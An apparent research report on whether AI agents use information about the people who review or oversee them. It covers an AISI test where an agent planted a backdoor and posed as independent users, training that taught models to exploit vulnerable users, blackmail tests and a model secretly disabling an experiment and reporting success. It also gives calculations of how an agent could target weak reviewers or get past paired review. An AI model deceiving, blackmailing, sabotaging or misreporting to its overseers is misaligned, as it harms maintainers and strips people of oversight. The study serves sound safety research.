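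It is uncertain whether the agent acted on its own. Its anonymous operator came forward after six days and, according to Shambaugh, denied directing the attack or reading it before publication. The operator said they gave the agent very little guidance, sending messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". A file defining the agent's personality included instructions to push back and not to stand down, but none to harm anyone. The agent may have written some of that file itself, since OpenClaw allows agents to edit it.

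Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an agent. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period, which he considers too fast for a human to have done the research and writing. This is good evidence that software wrote the post, but the operator could have requested it with a single message. Nobody can verify the operator's account, and the only independent record is the agent's activity on GitHub.

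In Shambaugh's view, whether the agent acted alone hardly changes the danger, since a person could use such agents to harass thousands of people cheaply. The question matters more for judging the models, because the case shows a model using information about a gatekeeper against him without instructions only if the agent acted alone.

### The AI Security Institute's test, July 2026

In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 test runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Most of these actions were part of a single sustained effort by an agent running Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work.

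The gatekeeper in this case was the maintainer of myNetwork, a network scanning program, who had no connection to AISI. According to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, the agent searched the internet for terms from the fictional exercise, and coincidental matches led it to two real developers. It then wrongly concluded that a computer in the exercise would automatically install an update to their software, so it decided to put harmful code into the real program to get into the simulated network.

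The agent collected the developers' email addresses and studied their activity on GitHub. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that the agent used the dates of past code changes to estimate when its target would be online. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, an agent signed off in Danish when it wrote to a Danish-speaking maintainer. This is weak evidence, but if the comment is right, the sign-off is the clearest example of tailoring in the incident.

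The agent then submitted a pull request that combined a real bug fix with hidden harmful code. It created a second account, posing as an independent user who had checked the change and found it safe. It also wrote to the developers under invented names. Some of these messages contained harmful files, and others urged the maintainer to accept the request. AISI could not determine whether anyone opened them.

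A computer science student, Sinan Can Demir, noticed the harmful code and posted a public warning. The agent replied from both its accounts, insisting he was mistaken. In a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026), Demir recalls that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He confirmed his suspicion with the help of Claude, a chatbot from the same company as the model behind the attack. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons. Demir had in effect provided a second review, which some projects require before approving any change.

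AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. The attempt took 34.5 hours, whereas Jia Tan needed more than a year to gain control of XZ Utils.

The agent's research helped it reach the maintainers, but its most effective known move, having two apparently separate people disagree with Demir, required no facts about anyone. Their disagreement made Demir doubt himself. The agent had no reason to research him in advance, since he had found the project by chance while looking for work to add to his résumé. Invented supporters had also pressured Collin. In both cases, the attacker exploited the common tendency to assume that people are right when several of them agree.

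Another agent in the same exercise also tried to deceive a gatekeeper it could not identify. After GitHub suspended its account, the agent posed as a human in its appeal.

### What AISI's agents were told and what they may have believed

AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It does this to measure what models can do, and the public cannot use the models in this configuration. The instructions did not prohibit deceiving people or specify which uses of the internet were off limits.

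Gooding reports that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt mistakenly prohibited the intended way into the network, which made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI believes that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But the mistake cannot explain all the unsanctioned actions, because some agents took them even with the correct instructions.

It is also unclear whether the agent knew it was acting in the real world. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent's written reasoning sometimes suggested that it did, and at other times that it thought everything was part of the test. If it thought the maintainers weren't real, the incident is weaker evidence that it would deceive people it knew to be real.

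The incident does show planning about how a reader would react. Willison describes a diagram from AISI's technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning before it posted from the second account. The agent planned to wait a few minutes "so it reads as independent feedback". This is evidence of intent under Carroll and colleagues' definition, because the agent was reasoning about how its behaviour would affect someone's beliefs. However, the plan would have suited almost any reader and did not depend on a profile.

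Outside experts disagree about how much can be inferred about the models from the incident. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argues that people had asked the agents to hack, and the agents did so. Schneier similarly concludes from the published prompt that the agents found loopholes rather than broke rules. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried, because agents from several developers have repeatedly chosen methods their operators had not authorised. These views are compatible, since nobody had asked the agent to deceive a maintainer, but its instructions had left it free to do so, and many ordinary workplace instructions do not mention deception either.

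### Why these cases give no success rate

These three cases became known because Freund found a bug, the Matplotlib agent published its own attack, and AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic rather than the messages to the developers. AISI is now auditing earlier tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Known cases leave out most failed attempts, which go unreported, and any successful attempts that nobody has discovered.

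This selection can distort the picture in either direction. Suppose that a share $s$ of attempts succeeds, and that successes become public with probability $a$ and failures with probability $b$. The share of successes among public cases is then

$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}.$$

One success in three known cases is almost no evidence of how often such attempts work, because successes and failures may become public at different rates. To take invented numbers, if only 2% of attempts succeed, but half of the successes and 0.5% of the failures become public, about two thirds of the public cases will be successes. If 40% succeed, but only 1% of the successes and 10% of the failures become public, about 6% of the public cases will be successes.

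AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 1 of its 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions totalled 17 for Mythos 5 and 2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but The Hacker News warns against using these totals to compare the models because AISI has not shown that it tested them under matching conditions. The same caution applies to the run counts. Many of the 19 actions had nothing to do with persuading a gatekeeper, and the campaign against the myNetwork maintainer came from a single run. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

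The cases also have no comparison group to show what personal facts contributed. The order of events can partly make up for this, as it does with Collin's early offer of a bigger role for Tan. The targets' own accounts would help more, but only Shambaugh has described in detail how he experienced the pressure. Collin did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment, and Reuters could not reach the myNetwork maintainer.

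The maintainers were also overseers only in the narrow sense that they could approve or refuse a change. They could not switch off the agents that approached them or influence the agents' training. The Matplotlib agent's operator was in charge of it but barely supervised it. AISI's staff were in charge of the agents in its test, and AISI reports no attempt by the agents to attack its systems. The agents targeted maintainers because the maintainers were blocking a task. A supervisor can also block a task, as in simulated blackmail experiments, but she would normally know that she was dealing with an AI system. Demir thought he was arguing with two people, which is probably why the second account made him doubt himself.

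## Tests of whether AI models adapt to the person judging them

The agents in these cases researched strangers who were blocking a task. An AI model can also adapt to people without researching them, because developers train models on human approval and people differ in what they approve of.

### How training can link a cue to an answer

Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, rate a coding model's reports on its own work while the model is being trained. The model can write a cautious report that lists the known problems with a code change, or a confident one that leaves them out. Ana approves 90% of the cautious reports and 40% of the confident ones. Ben approves 30% of the cautious reports and 80% of the confident ones.

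If the model writes a confident report with probability $p$, Ana's approval rate is $0.9 - 0.5p$ and Ben's is $0.3 + 0.5p$. When each of them rates half of the reports and the model can't tell them apart, the average approval rate is

$$\frac{(0.9-0.5p)+(0.3+0.5p)}{2}=0.6,$$

whatever the value of $p$. Training then has no reason to favour either kind of report.

Now suppose that Ben types short requests in lower case, while Ana writes full sentences. Nobody tells the model who they are or what they like, but the requests it receives differ in this way. At first it writes both kinds of report for both of them. Confident reports earn approval more often after short lower-case requests, and cautious reports do so after requests in full sentences, so training makes each kind more likely after the requests where it earns more approval. In the end the model writes confident reports that hide problems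 for Ben and cautious ones for Ana, and the average approval rate rises to 85%.

Being a rare kind of rater would do little to stop the model from learning Ben's preference. If he rated only 2% of the reports, learning it would raise the overall approval rate from 88.8% to 89.8%, which a developer might not notice. But he would still be 50 percentage points more likely to approve a confident report, so the model would learn as much from each of his ratings as before, though collecting enough of them would take longer.

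### Training on simulated users in 2024

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this mechanism with language models playing the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. The simulated users rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards the answers users had liked and away from the ones they had disliked.

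In the first experiments, the model could win over every user with harmful answers. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and agreeing with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only some users vulnerable, in conversations resembling therapy. The background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also did this when the text did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, so it could use other differences between the groups to identify them.

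Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but barely reduced its harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

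Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. One would expect this if a model behaves badly only with a few people whom the tests do not represent.

The experiment shows that training can teach a model to pick out people who reward harmful answers. It doesn't show how common such people are, because the researchers wrote the vulnerability into both the users' descriptions and their feedback, and no real person took part. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would give feedback like this, which is plausible.

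They expect paid raters to be harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the raters. The exception is when raters write the conversations themselves, as Ana and Ben did.

### Later tests with real feedback and automated graders

Training on real users' reactions can also produce unintended behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a model learned from messages that users had marked with a "love" reaction. Many of these messages contained affectionate farewells, and the share of the model's answers containing the word "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% under the strongest training. The model adapted to users in general, and the result is not evidence that it treated any of them differently.

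Adapting to one rater is harder if that rater's judgements are difficult to predict. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave language models, including DeepSeek-R1, one to eight examples of a person's earlier judgements and asked them to predict that person's verdicts on other pairs of answers. The models did much better than chance, but not significantly better than always guessing the person's most frequent verdict. This is weak evidence about what training could achieve, because the models saw very few examples and are far behind the best models of late 2026.

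The closest test so far of whether models adapt to their judge used an automated judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the program grading its work rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The model could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

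| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded completion made little difference. It almost stopped breaking its promise when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report.

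They also checked whether the late version had simply become more responsive to any authority. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the model became more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training. Its sensitivity changed much less when the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law against one another.

This is strong evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes its judge rewards. But the judge was a program with one fixed preference, which the documents stated repeatedly. A model would have to infer a human overseer's preferences from comments scattered over years. OpenAI also did not release these versions of o3 publicly, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

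### Sycophancy and stored information about users

Researchers have studied sycophancy more than any other form of adaptation to people. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the model should have corrected or challenged the user. It looks for the causes of sycophancy in training data and in the information a model receives about its user.

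They first examined three datasets of human choices between AI answers. In HH-RLHF, paid workers choose the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers to their own questions. Community Alignment contains choices made by people in five countries.

| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more with the user | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
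| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

People preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. This weakens the common explanation that raters teach models to flatter because they like flattery. A model trained on such data could still learn to agree with users who are wrong, if it links approval with agreement rather than with the user being right.

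When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This matters for the example of Ana and Ben because different groups of judges reward different things, although these groups also saw different questions and instructions.

Automated judges can add to the pressure on models to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with scoring rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when it was trained with rules that played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, so the result shows only that it can happen.

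Personal information had the largest effect in the study. The researchers gave 14 models messages written to elicit agreement with a particular invented user. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation with the user also raised it, but so did one with a different user. A long analytical text with no personal content slightly lowered it.

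The wrong person's conversation also had an effect, which suggests that some of the increase does not depend on knowing the user. Reading any personal conversation may make a model more agreeable, perhaps because the exchange then resembles a friendly chat. Researchers who tested models only with and without the user's profile would mistake this effect for adaptation to the individual.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested stored profiles and remembered conversations separately and together in 13 models. They made sure nothing in the memories helped to answer the question. Some questions came from an online forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute, and the models should have told users who were clearly at fault that they were. Across the study, personal information worsened sycophancy by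 61.7% on average. This figure is not comparable with the 6.97 points because the researchers scored sycophancy on their own scale, based partly on how far an answer drifted from one written without personal information.

### Following a preference without recording it

A company could try to catch harmful adaptation by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested whether this reasoning records a decision to fit the answer to the user. They gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was a plain summary or raw material such as emails, Slack messages or browser history. It appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had apparently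 used.

Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the user's preference, depending on where and how the evidence appeared. Each question came with evidence for one of two opposite preferences, so a model that picked a side at random would match about half the time. The figures therefore don't measure how often the preference changed the answer. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model, when asked without the evidence, had not committed to a position.

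Among answers that followed the preference, all 15 models recorded the decision to tailor in their reasoning less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded the decision less often when given raw material than when given a summary. The share of all answers that followed the preference without a record of the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool.

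Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning did not reliably close the gap. A separate AI monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, was also of limited help. When shown one answer that followed the preference and one that did not, it rated the first as more tailored 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the models' reasoning raised this by at most 2 percentage points.

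An office agent would usually learn about a reviewer by using tools to read her raw messages and comments. The models were least likely to mention the tailoring in their reasoning under those conditions. But the people in these three studies were users asking for help and did not decide whether to approve the model's work, so the models had nothing to gain from concealing a problem.

### Blackmail with an executive's private messages

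In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which the person did have power over the model. The researchers gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes 79% as the lowest rate, but the caption of an Anthropic chart in VentureBeat's article gives a range of 65% to 96%.

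Explicit instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the models' goals and the company's was enough to trigger harmful behaviour. Some models blackmailed the executive even when the replacement would have shared their goals.

In another version, the researchers had Claude assess whether the situation was real. Claude blackmailed in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded the situation was a test. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that low blackmail rates in obvious tests would hold in real use.

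Much of the criticism of the scenario comes from the researchers themselves. They acknowledged forcing the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas a real workplace would offer other options, such as raising an objection. They had not seen this kind of harmful behaviour in real deployments. One of them, Aengus Lynch, told VentureBeat that permission barriers mostly prevented AI systems from taking such actions.

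*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that makes the blackmail look less like a calculated plan. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not include work with tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI would in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

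If this explanation is correct, the rates are a poor guide to how often a model would use personal information in ordinary work, which rarely resembles a thriller. The behaviour could still be harmful, because an agent with access to email could act out the same story at a real company.

### Reruns on newer models

Later models take harmful actions much less often in the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and found no harmful action in 48 attempts, although the response limit cut some refusals short. With so few attempts, the average rate could still be as high as about 6%. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios.

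Some of the improvement comes from training on similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to near zero after training on invented scenarios that resembled the test. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training. In their experiments, training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of an AI advising people on ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and it improved behaviour more broadly.

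Newer models also recognise the scenarios as tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld full results because the model had often said it was being tested. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in the tests to show what it would do in a real emergency.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for failures in new scenarios. One of them comes closer than the blackmail did to a model using a profile of its overseer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a research agent, read the messages of a project lead who had overruled its objections to an experiment. It reasoned that she would notice if it cancelled the experiment and would probably restart it, so it secretly disabled part of the experiment and reported success. It admitted this only when she asked specific questions.

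Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs of this scenario. Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined. Lynch and colleagues warn against using such rates to rank models, because they had searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to some of the models. Gemini's output also included a suspicion that it was being tested in 12 of its 20 runs. In this case, a model predicted its overseer's reaction and avoided it without trying to persuade her. However, it only had to predict that she would notice a cancelled job, as almost any project lead would.

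### The experiment that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a test that varies only whether a model has information about its own human evaluator. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and Højmark and colleagues used an automated grader. The personalisation studies varied information about people who were not deciding whether to accept the work. Anthropic's blackmail test involved an overseer, but in the reported versions the researchers changed the threat, the model's goals or its instructions, and left the executive's affair available as leverage. Without the affair, the model could not have blackmailed him, but it might have lied to him or pleaded with him instead, so measuring the effect of the secret would require a version without it.

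A suitable experiment could use a coding agent and consenting human reviewers. Each code change would contain either a flaw the agent knew about or no flaw. The agent would describe the change in writing, and a reviewer would approve or reject the change. The researchers would randomly assign each task to one of four conditions, all using the same model and instructions.

| What the agent can read | Purpose |
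|---|---|
| Nothing about reviewers | Measures ordinary behaviour |
| How reviewers generally behave | Provides the best generic message |
| Another reviewer's history, labelled as this reviewer's | Shows the effect of having any personal material |
| This reviewer's real history | Shows what accurate information adds |

The histories should be of similar length and lie among the ordinary project files. The instructions should not mention them, because the test measures whether the agent uses them unprompted. AISI's sandboxed agent identified its operator because the researchers had told it to investigate. A prominent profile in the prompt could also reveal that the task is a test. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly for this reason.

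Before any reviewer made a decision, the researchers could count how often the agent disclosed the flaw in each condition, and check whether it left out the kinds of problem that the history showed the reviewer tended to miss. They could also ask independent readers which of two reviewers a description was written for. If the readers guessed correctly about half the time, the agent had probably not adapted its writing in any way those readers could detect.

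The reviewers' decisions would then show whether the adaptation worked. Good explanations should help reviewers approve sound changes and reject flawed ones, so a higher overall approval rate would not be a sign of manipulation. It would be worrying if reviewers approved more flawed changes when the agent had the real history than when it had general information about reviewers. The difference in approvals of flawed changes is $V$, the value of a profile to an agent trying to get bad work accepted. $V$ needs to be measured separately because a model that tries to manipulate people may not be good at it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success.

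The experiment would need to be large if the effect is small. Suppose reviewers approve 20% of flawed changes when the agent has general information. Detecting a rise to 40% with the usual 80% probability would take about 80 flawed changes in each of the two conditions, while detecting a rise to 25% would take about 1,100. Repeated decisions by the same reviewer are not independent, so the experiment would need more flawed changes than these estimates.

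A second version could test whether training creates the behaviour. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same reviewers' approvals, but show only one copy which reviewer had rated each change. If only that copy learned to disclose different flaws to different reviewers, this would show that the mechanism in the example of Ana and Ben works with real people.

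## How far the findings carry over to people who oversee AI

Phishing trials provide the best figures on how personal information changes what people do, but a reviewer deciding on a code change is in a different position from an employee clearing her inbox. Some differences make the reviewer harder to steer, and others make the reviewer easier to steer.

### Five differences between a phishing target and an overseer

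Approving a code change usually takes more effort than clicking a link, which gives a reviewer more time to notice a problem. But an extra step often fails to stop people. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month trial in which a large company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. The employees clicked 6,680 times, and in 73% of those cases they went on to do something more dangerous, such as entering a password. Many phishing emails also fail because nobody reads them. At the university in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, staff opened only 35% of the test emails in the campaigns that tracked opening. Click rates therefore probably understate how often a message deceives the people who read it, and a reviewer can't ignore a change that is waiting for her decision.

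An overseer's job is to look for faults, so she is alert, which makes her harder to steer. Lain and colleagues tested the effect of alertness by randomly assigning some employees to see a warning above each phishing email. Employees without warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group with a short warning clicked 1,427 times, or 64% less. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion was hardly more effective. But these warnings appeared on actual phishing emails. A reminder to be careful that appears on every code change doesn't help a reviewer identify the dangerous ones, and she will probably stop noticing it.

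Independent evidence could protect an overseer even more. A reviewer can run the code herself or ask a colleague who knows the payment system. This makes her much harder to steer, as long as the evidence doesn't come from the agent. If the agent wrote the tests as well as the code, and she reads only its summary of the results, she is in much the same position as someone judging an email by its text.

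A mistake can also have worse consequences for an overseer than clicking on a test email has for an employee, which should make her more careful. However, rejecting sound work causes delays and arguments with colleagues. Threatening people with penalties may not help. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) cites research that found deterrents attached to phishing training did more harm than good.

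Repeated contact makes an overseer easier to steer, or at least gives an agent more chances to succeed. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial with 19,789 employees of a large Californian hospital system, who received one test phishing email a month for eight months. In the first month, 9.7% clicked. By the end, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the first seven emails. A coding agent might send one reviewer eight changes in a day.

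A single decision by an alert reviewer who checks the code herself is probably harder to influence than a click. This advantage shrinks as she makes more decisions and relies more on the agent's own account of its work.

### Whether training makes people resistant

Overseers' professional training may not protect them from tricks that work on ordinary staff, since the phishing trials provide little evidence that short training courses help people resist them.

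The hospital system randomly assigned its employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group. People in the training groups who clicked saw a lesson on phishing, while those in the control group saw an error page. On average, the training groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's, and their odds of failing were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval 5% to 14%). Ho and colleagues also found no significant relationship between failing a test and how recently someone had completed the required annual security course.

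The choice of message mattered far more than training. A notice about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. For the vacation notice, the failure rate was 31.0% without training and between 29.9% and 32.0% with it. An attacker could have predicted some of the differences between messages without knowing anything about individuals. *Not All Victims Are Created Equal* (Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, 2024) found that difficulty scores on the NIST Phish Scale closely matched the click rates at a university.

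The training may have failed partly because people ignored it. More than half of the sessions lasted less than 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing later tests than others in the interactive groups. This may be because careful people are more likely to finish such lessons, although employees who completed a lesson without interactive questions did no better than those who skipped it.

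An earlier trial, analysed by Lain and colleagues, had worse results. Half of the employees saw a training page after falling for an email. This half clicked 3,593 times, 16% more than the 3,087 clicks by the half without training. The researchers suggest that the training may have given people a false sense of security. According to Ho and colleagues, a smaller follow-up study by Lain's group found that training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future failures. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) base their title's conclusion on an experiment with 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm.

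The most favourable recent result comes from Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They followed about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a test email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The share of test emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter. But the study had no untrained control group. The messages also changed during the year, and their individual success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, so less convincing messages later in the year could explain part of the decline.

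Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, and attribute this to the training. But chance alone would produce a similar figure. Each employee received about 10 emails, and 5.1% of all emails succeeded. At that rate, if everyone had been equally likely to fail and had learned nothing, about 78% of those who failed would have failed only once.

These trials tested brief lessons on a subject that most of the employees had no professional interest in, so they don't rule out that years of reviewing code help people find bad code. But that experience may not protect a reviewer from a misleading story about who wrote a change or why it is urgent. Lasse Collin knew XZ Utils better than anyone, and the attacker got past him by earning his trust as a contributor. Tóth and colleagues' most successful message, with a rate of 36%, looked like a routine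 notice from Jira, a program that many software teams use to track their work. It contained the recipient's name and said that someone had mentioned them. Only 2 of the 30 groups of employees received it, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the result suggests that familiar work tools can make people less careful.

### Getting past one person in ten, or two out of two

The value of an overseer profile also depends on how many people an agent has to get past. In the German field trial, Czybik and colleagues recorded matched click rates of 5.9% for generic emails and 10.4% for tailored ones among staff with public information. The results below use these rates only as an illustration, because nobody knows the corresponding rates for reviewers approving flawed changes.

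Suppose an agent can submit the same flawed change to ten reviewers and needs only one of them to approve it. If each reviewer decides independently with a probability $p$ of approving, the chance of at least one approval is

$$1-(1-p)^{10}.$$

This gives about 45% for the generic message and 67% for the tailored one. Most phishing attackers are in this position, because one stolen password may be enough to get into an organisation.

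If two reviewers must both approve the change and they decide independently, the chance that both approve is $p^2$, or about 0.3% for the generic message and 1.1% for the tailored one. Adding a second reviewer therefore reduces the tailored rate about tenfold, from 10.4% to 1.1%. Removing the profile but keeping a single reviewer reduces it by less than half, from 10.4% to 5.9%.

The tenfold reduction depends on the two reviewers being independent, and they might not be. The second reviewer may read the first one's comments before deciding, or may trust a senior colleague and approve whatever he approves. Both may also rely on the same test report from the agent, so a false report can mislead them both even if they never speak to each other.

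A simple model shows how quickly this weakens the protection. Suppose that with probability $c$ the second reviewer follows the first, and otherwise makes an independent decision. The chance that both approve is then

$$p\,\bigl(c+(1-c)\,p\bigr).$$

| How often the second reviewer follows the first | Generic message | Tailored message |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| One time in ten | 0.9% | 2.0% |
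| Half the time | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Always | 5.9% | 10.4% |

If the second reviewer follows the first only one time in ten, the tailored message succeeds almost twice as often as it would against independent reviewers. If she follows half the time, adding her gives about as much protection as removing the profile, and if she always follows, adding her gives no protection.

An unusually convincing message can also get past two people who don't influence each other, so a second reviewer helps least against the most convincing messages. In the hospital trial, employees clicked on about 12.7% of emails. Two people responding separately to an email with that click rate would both click about 1.6% of the time. For the vacation notice, which had a click rate of 30.8%, both would click about 9.5% of the time ($0.308^2$).

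### When an agent can choose its reviewer

The calculations so far assume that all reviewers are equally easy to deceive. Suppose instead that nine out of ten reviewers approve a flawed change 2% of the time and the tenth approves one 40% of the time. If the company assigns reviewers at random, a flawed change succeeds in

$$\frac{9\times 2\%+40\%}{10}=5.8\%$$

of cases. Tailoring that worked as well as it did in the German trial would raise this to about 10%. An agent that can predict which reviewer is the weak one, and can send its changes to her, succeeds 40% of the time without changing a word.

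Prediction could therefore matter more than tailoring, even if the prediction is often wrong. If the agent picks out the weak reviewer half the time and otherwise chooses at random, it still succeeds in about 23% of cases. Adding a second, independent reviewer would reduce the agent's best chance from 40% to 0.8%, because the agent would also have to get past one of the other nine.

An agent that can't choose its reviewer may still be able to put a flaw where she rarely looks. Assigning reviewers at random would then help only if they overlooked different things.

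Evidence on repeat clicking provides a rough check on whether people differ this much. In the invented team, a reviewer who had approved one flawed change would approve the next one 28% of the time, compared with 4% for a reviewer who had rejected one. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, the corresponding click rates were 20% and 9%, a much smaller difference. But a group of ten in which nine people click 7% of the time and one very vulnerable person clicks 40% of the time would produce almost the same two rates. Targeting that person would raise the success rate from about 10% to 40%, a fourfold increase, compared with a sevenfold increase in the invented team.

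Other mixtures would fit the university's figures about as well, such as seven people who click 4% of the time and three who click 25%. These mixtures also assume that people click repeatedly only because of lasting differences between them, but one click may itself make the next more likely. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* puts this effect at 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points of an unadjusted difference of 11.6, so lasting differences would account for about 40% to almost 90% of the repeat clicking. The paper concludes that they account for most of it, but this is true only if the effect of a click is below about 5.8 points.

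The hospital trial also suggests that some people are considerably more vulnerable than others. If all employees had been equally likely to click, only about 1% would have failed four or more tests, but 3.5% did. In a study described by Ho and colleagues, people who had failed at least five tests in two years were given intensive training, but they still failed more often than their colleagues on five further tests. In the study by Canham and colleagues, repeat clickers spent less time working online than others but checked their email more often, so their habits may matter as well as their judgement.

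People differ even more in whether they report problems. At the university studied in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, people who had reported one phishing email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for those who had not. An agent trying to avoid detection might therefore learn more from who has reported problems than from who has missed them.

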